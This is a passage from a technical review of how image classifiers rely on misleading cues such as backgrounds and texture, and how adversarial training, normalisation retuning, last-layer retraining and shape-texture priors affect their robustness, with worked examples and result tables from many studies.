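In the two-feature model, each feature supplies its own evidence about the label. Moayeri and colleagues, by contrast, analyse a linear model in which the label depends only on valid features and random noise. The misleading cue is correlated with the valid features but adds no information about the label once they are known. With enough data, ordinary least squares gives the cue no weight, so a prior can't reduce the model's reliance on the cue but might increase it.

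Suppose that the valid feature x has a standard deviation of 1 and that the label is x plus a little noise. The cue z has standard deviation k and correlation r with x. Ridge regression with penalty v then gives weights in the ratio

w_z / w_x = v·k·r / (k²(1 − r²) + v).

Without a penalty, the ratio of the cue's weight to the valid feature's weight is zero. With k = 1, r = 0.9 and v = 0.25, it is 0.225/0.44 ≈ 0.51. The penalty favors using both features because splitting a weight of 1 equally between two similar features halves it, from 1² to 0.5² + 0.5². In a linear model, noise augmentation has the same effect because it is equivalent to ridge regression.

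Adversarial training also penalises the weights. Moayeri and colleagues show that the adversarial loss is approximately

0.36 · σ² + (0.80 · σ + ε · ‖w‖)²,

where σ² is the average squared error on unaltered data and ‖w‖ depends on the norm that limits the attack:

- With an l1 limit, which applies to the total change across all features, ‖w‖ is the largest weight. Sharing weight equally among the features keeps this small. Under very strong attacks, the cues' share of the squared weights therefore approaches their share of the features. With six cues and four valid features, this is 60%.
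- With an l2 limit, ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Dividing weight between correlated features reduces the length, so reliance on the cue grows with ε.
- With an l-infinity limit, ‖w‖ is the sum of the absolute weights. Dividing the same total weight between two features saves nothing, so a cue with a small scale gets no weight.

In the example with x and z, the cue gets weight under an l-infinity limit only if k·r is greater than 1. A small increase in either weight adds the same amount to the penalty, but the reduction in error depends on the feature's covariance with the remaining error. This covariance is k·r times as large for the cue as for the valid feature. With r = 0.9, the cue's standard deviation must therefore be more than about 1.11 times that of the valid feature.

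Moayeri and colleagues also explain the difference by how the attacker can distribute the perturbation. If a model uses only the valid features, an attacker with an l1 or l2 limit can concentrate the whole perturbation on them. If the model also uses the cue, the attacker has to divide the perturbation between the cue and the valid features. An attacker with an l-infinity limit can change every feature by the full amount, so the cue offers protection only if its scale is large enough to withstand that change.

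### Adversarial training and backgrounds

To test whether this happens in deep networks, Moayeri and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained ResNets, all trained on ImageNet. Of the 20 adversarially trained networks, half were trained with l2 attacks and half with l-infinity attacks, at five strengths each.

One test used ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and places the objects on new backgrounds. The background comes from another image of the same class in one version and from an image of a random class in the other. The difference in a network's accuracy between the two versions shows how much worse it does when the background no longer matches the object.

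The other test used Waterbirds, whose 4,795 training images include only 56 waterbirds on land. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained a new final layer on Waterbirds. They then compared accuracy on birds shown against their usual background with accuracy on birds shown against the opposite one.

| Test | l2 networks with a larger gap than standard | l-infinity networks with a larger gap than standard |
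|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

On ImageNet-9, replacing matching backgrounds with random ones caused a relative drop in accuracy of 9.7% for a standard ResNet-50 and 18.9% for the ResNet-50 trained with the strongest l2 attacks. The difference between the two norms broadly agrees with the linear model.

Another possible explanation is that the network lost features it needed to recognise objects, without representing backgrounds any more strongly. Adversarial training lowered the ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 75.8% to 56.1% at the strongest l2 setting, so it may have lost such features. In Waterbirds, for example, the features of a bird's bill may be easier to lose than those of a lake. The network would still depend relatively more on the background, but for a different reason than in the linear model, where dividing the weight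 makes an attack harder. The Waterbirds test can't separate these explanations because the networks were adversarially trained on ImageNet, before they saw any Waterbirds images.

Moayeri and colleagues tried to account for differences in ImageNet accuracy by dividing each network's accuracy under shift by its accuracy on ImageNet. For common corruptions, this ratio was roughly the same in standard and adversarially trained networks. For ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects taken in people's homes, the ratio was lower in the adversarially trained networks. The researchers attribute this to ObjectNet's unusual backgrounds. But its objects also appear at unusual angles, which change their visible shape, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the background.

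A more direct test adds noise to either the object or its surroundings and compares how much accuracy drops. On a dataset with ten broad classes, networks trained with stronger attacks were less sensitive to the object relative to the background, under both norms. On a dataset with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, this held only for l2 training. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that with so many classes, a smaller change can make a background indicate the wrong class, so background cues have a smaller scale. This explanation would fit the linear model, but they did not measure the scale.

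They also planted a colour cue in CIFAR-10 and trained networks on it without an adversary. The more reliably the colour predicted the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test images kept the cue. Accuracy rose up to four times as much under attack as it did on unaltered images. A misleading cue can therefore be hard for an adversary to reverse and still fail on data from another source.

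### When l-infinity attacks reduce the use of a cue

The linear model of Moayeri and colleagues doesn't explain why l-infinity training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds in some wider ResNets. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies a model in which this can happen.

Their main model has one valid feature and one cue. The valid feature is centred on +μ₁ for one class and −μ₁ for the other, with Gaussian noise. The cue is centred on +μ₂ or −μ₂ and has the same sign as the label with probability ζ. Because the valid feature is noisy, even ordinary training gives the cue some weight. To simplify the mathematics, they replace adversarial training with two stages. They fit a linear classifier to unaltered data, use it to attack the data, and fit a second classifier to the attacked data. In the test data, the cue agrees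 with the label only half the time.

Wang and colleagues found that l2 attacks gave no consistent improvement. When the cue was moderately correlated with the label, small l-infinity attacks improved test accuracy for a wide range of feature strengths (how easily each feature separated the classes). When the correlation was very strong, l-infinity attacks helped if the valid feature separated the classes better than the cue did and hurt if the cue separated them better.

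A least-squares version of the model shows why. Let both features have noise of variance 1. The cue's amplitude, or average movement with the label, is (2ζ − 1)·μ₂, because the examples in which it points the wrong way cancel some of those in which it points the right way. An l-infinity attack subtracts ε from the amplitude of both features, which removes a larger share of the smaller one. The classifier therefore relies less on the cue if

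(2ζ − 1) · μ₂ < μ₁.

If the cue is right 60% of the time, the condition is 0.2·μ₂ < μ₁, which holds even if the cue is four times as large as the valid feature. If the cue is right 95% of the time, the condition is 0.9·μ₂ < μ₁, so the valid feature must be more than 90% as large as the cue.

An l2 attack changes each feature in proportion to its weight. It therefore removes a share of each feature's amplitude that is inversely proportional to the feature's variance within a class. The cue varies more within a class than the valid feature does because it sometimes indicates the wrong class, so the attack removes a larger share of the valid feature and increases the network's reliance on the cue.

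Wang and colleagues confirmed their results with both the two-stage method and ordinary adversarial training, but only for a linear classifier on two-dimensional artificial data. They acknowledge that it is hard to measure how well a feature separates the classes in real images. The model therefore explains how l-infinity training can help, but can't yet predict whether it will help for a given set of photographs.

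### The condition for help or harm

Suppose that the valid features contribute V to a linear score on average and the cue contributes S. A prior reduces these to a·V and b·S, where a and b are the fractions that remain, and reduces the noise in each part by the same fraction. When the cue points to the wrong class, the average score is

a·V − b·S.

Multiplying the whole score by a positive constant doesn't change its sign, so only the ratio b/a matters. Lowering this ratio always raises accuracy on examples where the cue misleads. The prior therefore helps if b < a, that is, if it weakens the misleading cue more than the valid features.

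For example, let the valid contribution be V = 2 and the cue's contribution be S = 3. Without the prior, the average score is −1 when the cue misleads, and the classifier is usually wrong. A prior that keeps 80% of the valid contribution and 20% of the cue's raises the score to 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. A prior that keeps 40% of the valid contribution and 90% of the cue's lowers it to 0.8 − 2.7 = −1.9, even though it also reduces the use of the cue in absolute terms.

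This condition explains why the two main experiments had different results. Edge maps removed nearly all the tint but kept enough of the shapes for the network to classify the images about as well as before. Training with l2 attacks seems to have weakened object features more than background features.

It also explains why the same penalty on a network's weights can have opposite effects. Sagawa and colleagues increased the usual l2 penalty 10,000-fold on Waterbirds. With otherwise ordinary training, average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 95.7%, but accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. Birds on the opposite background are rare in training, so a network that can no longer fit every image can get them wrong with little increase in its average loss. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) studies cues that appear in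 only a few training images. In its linear analysis, an l2 penalty can reduce the use of such a cue and improve accuracy, because the cue lowers the average loss too little to offset the penalty on its weight.

Weakening the cue may reduce accuracy if the cue remains valid in use. The condition treats the valid features as a single block, but a prior may discard some and keep others, leaving the network with less reliable evidence. When Jain and colleagues trained on all of CIFAR-10, which has no planted cue, Sobel edge maps lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 86.2%. A prior that suppresses the misleading cue can therefore reduce accuracy overall if that cue has little influence to begin with.

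### Choosing a prior before deployment

Checking the condition directly requires identifying the cue and finding images in which it fails. In-distribution accuracy can't replace this check, because a network that relies only on the tint would do very well on other images tinted the same way.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove a related result for linear regression with many inputs in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. To measure reliance on a cue, they replace the valid part of the input with an unrelated one, such as replacing a boat with a truck but keeping the blue background, and calculate how much the output still varies with the original label. Without a ridge penalty, this reliance is zero on average. At the penalty that minimises in-distribution test loss, reliance is positive and still increasing with the penalty. Tuning the penalty in the usual way therefore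 selects a model that uses the cue, and the test loss does not reveal this.

When the misleading cue is known, training can counter it without a prior against a whole family of features. Sagawa and colleagues divided the Waterbirds images into the four combinations of bird and background and trained the network to minimise its loss on whichever combination had the highest loss. With the same strong l2 penalty, accuracy on the worst combination was 84.6%, compared with 21.3% for ordinary training. But this method requires a background label for every training image.

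If the misleading cue is unknown, using several priors avoids relying on a single feature family. Jain and colleagues found that networks with different priors tend to make different mistakes even without a planted cue. On ordinary STL-10 with 1,000 labelled images, they measured the correlation between two networks in whether each classified a test image correctly. It was 0.52 for two Canny networks that started from different random weights, but only 0.21 for a Canny network and a patch-limited one. An ensemble of the Canny and patch-limited networks was 61.4% accurate, compared with 57.1% for two standard networks. After co-training, a new standard network reached 67.3% with labels from the Canny and patch-limited pair and 61.2% with labels from two standard networks.

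The general advantage of diverse priors depends on having few labels. With 4,000 labelled images, co-training two standard networks did better than co-training the pair with different priors (78.9% against 77.4%). On ImageNet, an ensemble of two standard networks was 63.4% accurate, compared with 59.4% for an ensemble of a Sobel network and a patch-limited network. Jain and colleagues argue that diverse priors can still help when labels are plentiful if the labelled data contain a misleading cue.

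Disagreement between the networks can also be a warning. If two networks agree on the training data but often disagree on new images, at least one of them may rely on a feature that no longer predicts the label. The disagreement doesn't show which one, and co-training can only use the networks' confidence to decide. Co-training worked in both experiments with a planted cue, but those cues were colours that the edge-map networks could hardly detect. A cue such as water behind a bird could be visible in both edge maps and small patches. Both networks might then make the same mistakes and be unable to correct each other.

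## Adjusting a trained network without teaching it new features

Stylisation, noise augmentation and adversarial training retrain every layer of a network, so they could help by teaching it new features or by reweighting features that ordinary training already produces. To tell these apart, researchers adjust only a few numbers in a trained convolutional network and don't change its filters, the small grids of weights that it slides across an image to detect patterns. If accuracy on shifted images then rises sharply, ordinary training had probably learned useful features but given them too little weight.

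### Retuning the normalisation layers

A normalisation layer keeps the values inside a network in a steady range. It changes each value z to

γ · (z − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a set of such values. Training chooses the scale γ and the shift β. A γ near zero switches a feature off, and a large γ amplifies it.

Mummadi and colleagues took two of the ResNet-18s from their comparison of training sets, kept the filters fixed and retuned only the scales and shifts, separately for each corruption. The table gives percent accuracy on that same corruption.

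| Corruption | Photographs, before | Photographs, after | Edge maps, before | Edge maps, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 61.28 | 82.7 | 67.76 | 80.18 |
| Gaussian blur | 42.96 | 77.3 | 44.48 | 71.74 |
| Frost | 66.62 | 81.02 | 61.04 | 73.7 |
| Pixelation | 78.54 | 87.02 | 70.94 | 74.78 |

Retuning the photograph-trained network on stylised images, without changing its filters, raised its shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400 cue-conflict images. Training a whole network on stylised images and photographs gave 144, so most of the increase is possible with the original filters.

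These results don't show that augmentation works by reweighting. The networks were retuned on the same corruption used in the test, whereas training on stylised images includes no frost or pixelation. Mummadi and colleagues present the experiment as a way to study a network's features, not as a practical method. Fixed filters also don't guarantee fixed features, because changing the scales in an early layer changes the input to later filters. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that tuning only these parameters is effective even in ResNets with random filters.

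### Retraining the last layer

Retraining only the last layer, which weighs the features for each class, is reweighting in the strict sense, because the features themselves can't change. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, call their version deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on data with a misleading cue.
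2. Discard the last layer and keep the rest fixed.
3. From held-out images, take equal numbers of every combination of label and cue, so that the cue no longer predicts the label.
4. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights that lets it drop irrelevant features.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different balanced subsets, and average the weights.

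The method needs cue labels only for the held-out set, whereas Sagawa and colleagues' worst-combination method needs them for every training image. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the two, weighting average accuracy by how often each combination occurs in the training data. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Waterbirds, worst combination | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst combination | CelebA, average |
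|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.9 | 98.1 | 46.9 | 95.3 |
| Last layer retrained | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |
| Sagawa and colleagues' method | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 |

The standard network had evidently learned to recognise the birds. Even a network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds was 94% accurate on the worse of the two classes when the test images had a plain grey background, compared with 38.4% on the worst combination of bird and background. However, these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may not have learned the bird features from Waterbirds.

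Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested whether retraining the last layer helps by itself. On four benchmarks, it did no better than ordinary training when the held-out set had the same imbalance as the training set. A better-balanced held-out set greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of class and cue. The gain therefore depends on examples in which the cue fails. A feature prior has to work without such examples, so last-layer retraining shows how well a classifier can do with the existing features, but not how a feature prior would use them.

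### The same stylised images with and without new features

Kirichenko and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears more directly on feature priors, because it used no images from the shifted test sets. They retrained only the last layer of a standard ResNet-50 on stylised images, with or without ordinary photographs. They compared it with networks in which Geirhos and colleagues had trained every layer on the same kinds of images. The table gives shape bias and accuracy in percent.

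| Layers trained on stylised images | Training images | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Photographs | 21.4 | 76.0 | 23.8 | 39.8 |
| All | Stylised | 81.4 | 60.3 | 26.9 | 38.1 |
| Last only | Stylised | 34.0 | 65.1 | 24.6 | 36.7 |
| All | Both | 34.7 | 74.6 | 27.6 | 45.7 |
| Last only | Both | 30.6 | 74.5 | 27.2 | 40.7 |

Retraining the last layer on both kinds of images produces 3.4 of the 3.8 points that full training on them gains on ImageNet-R, but only 0.9 of the 5.9 points on ImageNet-C. Reweighting could therefore account for nearly all of the benefit on paintings and other renditions, whereas most of the benefit on corruptions requires changes to earlier layers. This may be because corruptions distort the features before they reach the last layer. The pattern was different in a vision transformer, where retraining the last layer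 on both kinds of images improved accuracy on ImageNet-C but not on ImageNet-R.

The experiment also shows that greater shape bias does not always come with greater robustness. Retraining the last layer on stylised images alone raised shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0% but lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C by three points. The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on both kinds of images and then on photographs alone has a shape bias of only 20.5%, yet it reaches 42.3% on ImageNet-C. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that such a network can have good shape features while its last layer gives more weight to texture.

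### Correcting the statistics of damaged images

Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which computes each feature's mean and standard deviation during training and keeps them fixed afterwards. These values can be wrong for degraded images. Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary photographs, but 0.5 and 0.25 in fog. A response of 1 is strong for a foggy image, but the stored values turn it into (1 − 2)/1 = −1, which indicates a weak response. With the values for fog, it becomes (1 − 0.5)/0.25 = +2.

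Schneider and colleagues recomputed μ and σ on the corrupted test images without using any labels or changing any weights. This reduced a ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 62.2. For small samples, they mixed the old and new values:

new μ = N/(N + n) · μ from training + n/(N + n) · μ from the n test images,

and likewise for σ². With N = 16, a single test image gets a weight of 1/17, and even this reduced the error to 71.4.

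The correction was also applied to networks trained with augmentation. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-C in percent, and the last two columns show the lead over the standard network in percentage points.

| Training | Before | After | Lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.2 | 50.7 | – | – |
| Stylised images and photographs | 45.2 | 53.1 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Learned noise | 50.4 | 58.0 | 11.2 | 7.3 |
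| AugMix | 48.3 | 59.8 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

After correction, the standard network does better on these corruptions than the uncorrected network trained on stylised images, without learning any new features. When both networks are corrected, stylisation's lead shrinks by more than half. Part of that lead may have come from keeping features closer to their usual range under corruption. Sturdier features would have the same effect, so the smaller lead doesn't rule out the popular account. AugMix keeps its whole lead after correction, so that lead must have another source.

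Schneider and colleagues conclude that the features a standard network relies on are still present in corrupted images. But they suggest that the features themselves are the main problem on ObjectNet, where the correction reduced the error only from 78.2% to 76.0%, and on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them, where the error stayed above 99%. Their own control weakens this inference. When they shuffled the ImageNet-C corruptions together, the correction reduced the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%, although it had helped on the same images when they were grouped by corruption. The method needs a shift that affects many images in the same way, so its failure on a varied dataset doesn't prove that useful features are missing.

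### Separate normalisation for adversarial images

Normalisation may also explain part of the accuracy loss caused by adversarial training. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) describes AdvProp, a method that trains a network on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images. Each kind of image has its own normalisation layers, and the two kinds share all the other layers. After training, the network keeps only the normalisation layers for ordinary images.

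Training a ResNet-50 on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images with shared normalisation lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.7% to 73.5%. With AdvProp, which uses separate normalisation layers for each kind of image, accuracy rose to 77.1%. The filters learned from both kinds of images, so this isn't a test of a fixed network. However, Xie and colleagues also ran finished networks with each set of normalisation layers in turn. A small EfficientNet was 77.1% accurate on ordinary photographs with the layers for ordinary images and 73.7% with the layers for adversarial ones. Both versions have the same filters, so normalisation alone accounts for the difference.

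Ilyas and colleagues' experiments suggested that adversarial training lowers accuracy because it stops the network from using predictive but non-robust features. The AdvProp results suggest that some of this loss is avoidable, at least when training also includes ordinary images. The normalisation layers for ordinary images might restore the weight given to non-robust features, or they might fit the statistics of ordinary images better. Xie and colleagues aimed to improve recognition rather than resistance to attacks, and their accuracy figures don't show which explanation is right.

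AdvProp also improved robustness to corruptions. For a large EfficientNet, the mean corruption error was 59.4 with standard training, 56.0 with shared normalisation and 52.9 with AdvProp, while accuracy on ordinary photographs rose from 84.5% to 85.2%.

### When reweighting is not enough

Giving some training examples more weight than others can't recover a feature that the network never computes. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives a simple mathematical example in which the label depends on one input but the representation keeps only another, unrelated input. Even exactly correct weights can't remove the resulting error.

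Kirichenko and colleagues looked for features that networks fail to learn, using images made of two halves and networks that had not been pretrained on ImageNet. The top half showed a misleading cue, a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed a harder pair of classes. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks were 0% accurate on the worst combination of digit and class. With a new last layer, they could still identify the bottom half accurately when it showed other digits or clothing, but not when it showed cars and trucks. When the digit matched the label in only 99% of the training images, networks with a new last layer could identify cars and trucks too. A feature is therefore most likely to be missing if it is much harder to learn than a cue that always predicts the label in training.

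Results on medical images are less clear-cut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, studied photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches appeared beside nearly half of the benign lesions but none of the malignant ones. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. The original training set had more than seven benign images for every malignant one, while the retraining set had equal numbers. Accuracy on malignant lesions may therefore have improved partly because the new last layer classified more lesions as malignant.

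Le and colleagues also found neurons that responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch when one was present. The new last layer can't keep one of a neuron's responses and discard the other. Le and colleagues caution that the maps they used to locate these responses may not be accurate.

#### Features that averaging mixes together

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trace this kind of mixing to average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average over all positions. Suppose a map responds with 4 to a digit in one half of an image and with 2 to a car in the other. The average is 3, and it would also be 3 if the responses were swapped. The last layer receives only the average, so it can't give the car more weight than the digit.

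One experiment measured the effect using images that joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, with the digit serving as a misleading cue for the photograph's class. The score is the photograph's share of the total change in output when each half is replaced separately with one from another image. For example, if replacing the photograph changes the output by 7 units and replacing the digit changes it by 3, the score is 7/(7 + 3) = 70%.

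| Method | Influence of the photograph (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard training with the cue | 69.9 |
| Last layer retrained | 81.6 |
| Last layer and last convolutional layer retrained | 85.7 |
| Average pooling replaced | 95.2 |
| Standard training without the cue | 95.6 |

The replacement for average pooling learns which positions to emphasise in each image and is trained with a new last layer on balanced data. Earlier layers stay fixed, so the information about the photograph was already in the feature maps. However, the digit and the photograph occupy separate halves of each image, so they are easy to separate by position. Choosing positions would help much less in separating texture from shape, since a cat's fur and its outline are in almost the same place.

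#### Information that the last layer has lost

Useful information may also disappear before the last layer. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, trained linear classifiers on different layers of fixed networks, using labelled images from the shifted data. In ResNets, the best earlier layer beat the last one by 16.8 points on digits with misleading colours, 6.3 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 1.6 points on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. In vision transformers, the difference ranged from −0.2 to 1.3 points. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models, where classifiers that estimate a model's uncertainty hold up better under shift when they use middle layers instead of the final one. A poor result from last-layer retraining therefore doesn't show that the whole network lacks the feature.

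*Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) tests how well linear readouts can estimate the position of a robot's gripper from the internal features of the model controlling it. Readouts fitted to the original data lost much of their accuracy on shifted data, and refitting them to the shifted data recovered only part of it. The recoverable loss reflects a mismatch between the original readouts and the features under the shift, which reweighting can correct. The remaining loss suggests that the features carry less information about the gripper's position under the shift, at least in a form that a linear readout can use.

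## Comparisons across many trained models

Researchers compare dozens of networks trained in different ways to see whether a preference for shape, or for certain frequencies, correlates with robustness in general. They have found no single preference that predicts robustness to every kind of shift. They also test whether robustness instead follows from in-distribution accuracy or from broader training data.

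### One architecture and 48 ways of training it

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* They used a single architecture because architecture can affect both a network's robustness and the features it uses, so comparing different architectures could produce a misleading correlation between the two. Fifteen of the networks came from one series of adversarial training runs. The others used standard training, various augmentations, stylised images, modern training recipes or contrastive learning, and one had random filters that stayed fixed during training.

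They measured three kinds of preference. Shape bias is the usual ratio from the cue-conflict test, despite the disputes over that measure.

Low-frequency bias is the share of a network's accuracy that remains when a filter removes fine detail. For example, a network that is 76% accurate on intact photographs and 38% accurate on filtered ones keeps half its accuracy, a score of 0.5. Gavrikov and Keuper averaged this share over four filters, which kept the lowest 10, 20, 30 and 40% of the frequencies. To measure high-frequency bias, they removed those bands and kept the rest. Because the tests are separate, a network can score high on both. The standard ResNet-50 scores 0.63 for low frequencies and 0.01 for high ones.

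The critical band is the range of frequencies in which added noise disrupts recognition. To measure it, researchers turned photographs grey, lowered the contrast and added noise of different strengths to one frequency range at a time. They then fitted a bell curve to the conditions in which accuracy fell below half of its noise-free value. The curve gives the band's width, its centre and the network's peak sensitivity to noise. People recognise objects through a band about one octave wide (its highest frequency is twice its lowest). Networks have much wider bands, so noise at more frequencies disrupts their recognition.

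### Correlations with and without adversarial training

The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with four kinds of accuracy. "Ordinary" covers ImageNet's test photographs, a relabelled version of them, and ImageNet-V2. "Damaged" covers ImageNet-C, the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, and the unfamiliar corruptions made by Mintun and colleagues. "Renditions" covers ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, and stylised photographs. "Attacked" covers ImageNet photographs under a weak l-infinity attack of 0.5/255. A dash means Gavrikov and Keuper found no statistically significant correlation.

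| Measure | Networks | Ordinary | Damaged | Renditions | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias | All | −0.76 | −0.53 | – | 0.47 |
| | Adversarially trained | −0.98 | −0.91 | – | – |
| | Others | −0.60 | – | 0.41 | – |
| Low-frequency bias | All | – | – | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| | Adversarially trained | −0.99 | −0.91 | – | – |
| | Others | – | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| High-frequency bias | All | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
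| | Adversarially trained | 0.81 | 0.75 | – | −0.59 |
| | Others | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Width of critical band | All | −0.72 | −0.76 | −0.31 | 0.49 |
| | Adversarially trained | −0.72 | −0.62 | – | 0.65 |
| | Others | −0.57 | −0.54 | – | – |

Across all 48 networks, stronger shape bias correlates with lower accuracy on corrupted images, contrary to the popular account. But the correlation disappears without the adversarially trained networks. In those networks, as the l-infinity limit on training perturbations rises from 0.5/255 to 8/255, shape bias rises from 0.37 to 0.72 and accuracy on ImageNet-C falls from 40.1% to 28.8%. Accuracy on clean photographs falls even further, from 73.7% to 54.5%, so shape bias may have little to do with the decline.

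Shape bias shows no overall relationship with accuracy on renditions, but among the networks without adversarial training the correlation is a modest 0.41, which fits the popular account. Among the adversarially trained networks, accuracy rises with shape bias up to about 0.5 and then falls, a pattern that a rank correlation can't capture.

Networks that can use high frequencies tend to do better on damaged images and renditions, which contradicts the idea that robust networks ignore fine detail. Among networks without adversarial training, those that cope well with the loss of fine detail also do better, so using both low and high frequencies seems to help. This agrees with the experiments on noise in patches, where a network became robust without losing its ability to use fine detail. However, even the best network classified only about 9% of images correctly from high frequencies alone,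 and Gavrikov and Keuper warn that such cues may be quirks of the dataset.

Networks with a narrower critical band tend to have higher accuracy on ordinary and corrupted images but lower accuracy under adversarial attack. The band's centre does not correlate with any of these accuracies. Peak sensitivity is hard to interpret because it is nearly the same in most networks.

Individual networks show that shape bias alone predicts little. The accuracies below, in percent, come from Gavrikov and Keuper's full results. DeepAugment, one of the augmentations, alters a photograph but leaves it recognisable. It passes the photograph through a network that compresses or sharpens images, while randomly distorting that network's weights and internal signals.

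| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.21 | 76.2 | 41.1 | 36.2 | 18.4 |
| Modern recipe | 0.17 | 80.3 | 50.0 | 41.6 | 39.9 |
| Noisy images | 0.51 | 67.2 | 44.4 | 36.6 | 48.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.52 | 75.8 | 59.5 | 46.8 | 40.4 |
| Adversarial, l-infinity limit 2/255 | 0.54 | 69.1 | 37.5 | 39.3 | 65.3 |
| Stylised images only | 0.81 | 60.2 | 39.8 | 40.2 | 12.3 |

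Three of these networks have almost the same shape bias, but their ImageNet-C accuracies differ by up to 22 points. The modern recipe lowers shape bias slightly but improves accuracy on every test.

Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that no single bias explains how well a network generalises overall, but that a bias may still be useful in combination with other properties. Their averages depend on the choice of test sets. For example, the network trained only on stylised images is 90.9% accurate on stylised test images, compared with 37.1% for the standard network. This gap raises its average for renditions far more than its four-point lead on ImageNet-R does.

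### Images on which texture is the better guide

Averages over many corruptions and classes can also hide cases where a preference for shape does harm. In *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases in 64 animal classes and 64 classes of man-made objects from ImageNet, each with about 1,300 images.

Qiu and colleagues first trained some ResNet-50s on images that kept mainly shape, such as edge maps, and others on shuffled patches, which kept mainly texture. The texture networks were more accurate on animals (75% against 68%), and the shape networks were more accurate on man-made objects (72% against 64%). After the ImageNet-C corruptions, the texture networks were still slightly more accurate on animals (26% against 24%) but much less accurate on objects (20% against 33%). Qiu and colleagues suggest that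 an object's shape follows from its function, whereas an animal's shape is less closely tied to what defines its class.

They then trained two networks on all 128 classes, one with half of its images converted to shape images and the other with half converted to shuffled patches. They trained another pair using AugMix with only some of its operations. Changes of colour and tone disturb texture and so favour shape, while shifts, shears and rotations disturb shape and so favour texture. The table gives accuracy in percent.

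| Corruption | Shape images | Shuffled patches | AugMix favouring shape | AugMix favouring texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 42.4 | 42.7 | 46.4 | 57.1 |
| Glass blur | 37.2 | 39.9 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| Motion blur | 45.1 | 46.1 | 50.9 | 66.9 |
| Zoom blur | 44.2 | 50.8 | 50.9 | 64.9 |
| Elastic distortion | 56.6 | 60.5 | 64.4 | 69.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 32.1 | 23.4 | 52.7 | 43.0 |
| Frost | 46.4 | 33.9 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
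| Average of all 15 | 45.6 | 41.3 | 58.1 | 55.4 |

The shape-biased networks are better on average but worse on every kind of blur and on elastic distortion, which bends the image. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to these corruptions damaging shape more than texture, which is plausible for bending. For motion blur, the large gap between the AugMix networks may also arise because the blur resembles overlaid, shifted copies of a photograph. Qiu and colleagues note that these corrupted images may be closer to the texture-biased network's training images.

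#### Combining shape and texture for each image

Qiu and colleagues designed a method, Shape-Texture Adaptive Recombination (STAR), that changes the balance from image to image:

1. A shared network extracts features from the image.
2. Three small classifiers use these features. One trains with the changes that disturb texture, another with those that disturb shape, and the last with both.
3. With the shared network fixed, a fourth component learns to give the classifiers weights that add up to 1.
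4. The final prediction is the weighted average of the three predictions.

Suppose a photograph of a cat is blurred. The shape classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.3, the texture classifier 0.8 and the mixed classifier 0.6. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the combined probability is 0.06 + 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.64. On average, STAR also gave the texture classifier the largest weight on blurred images (0.453), but it gave the shape classifier the largest weight on pixelated ones (0.503).

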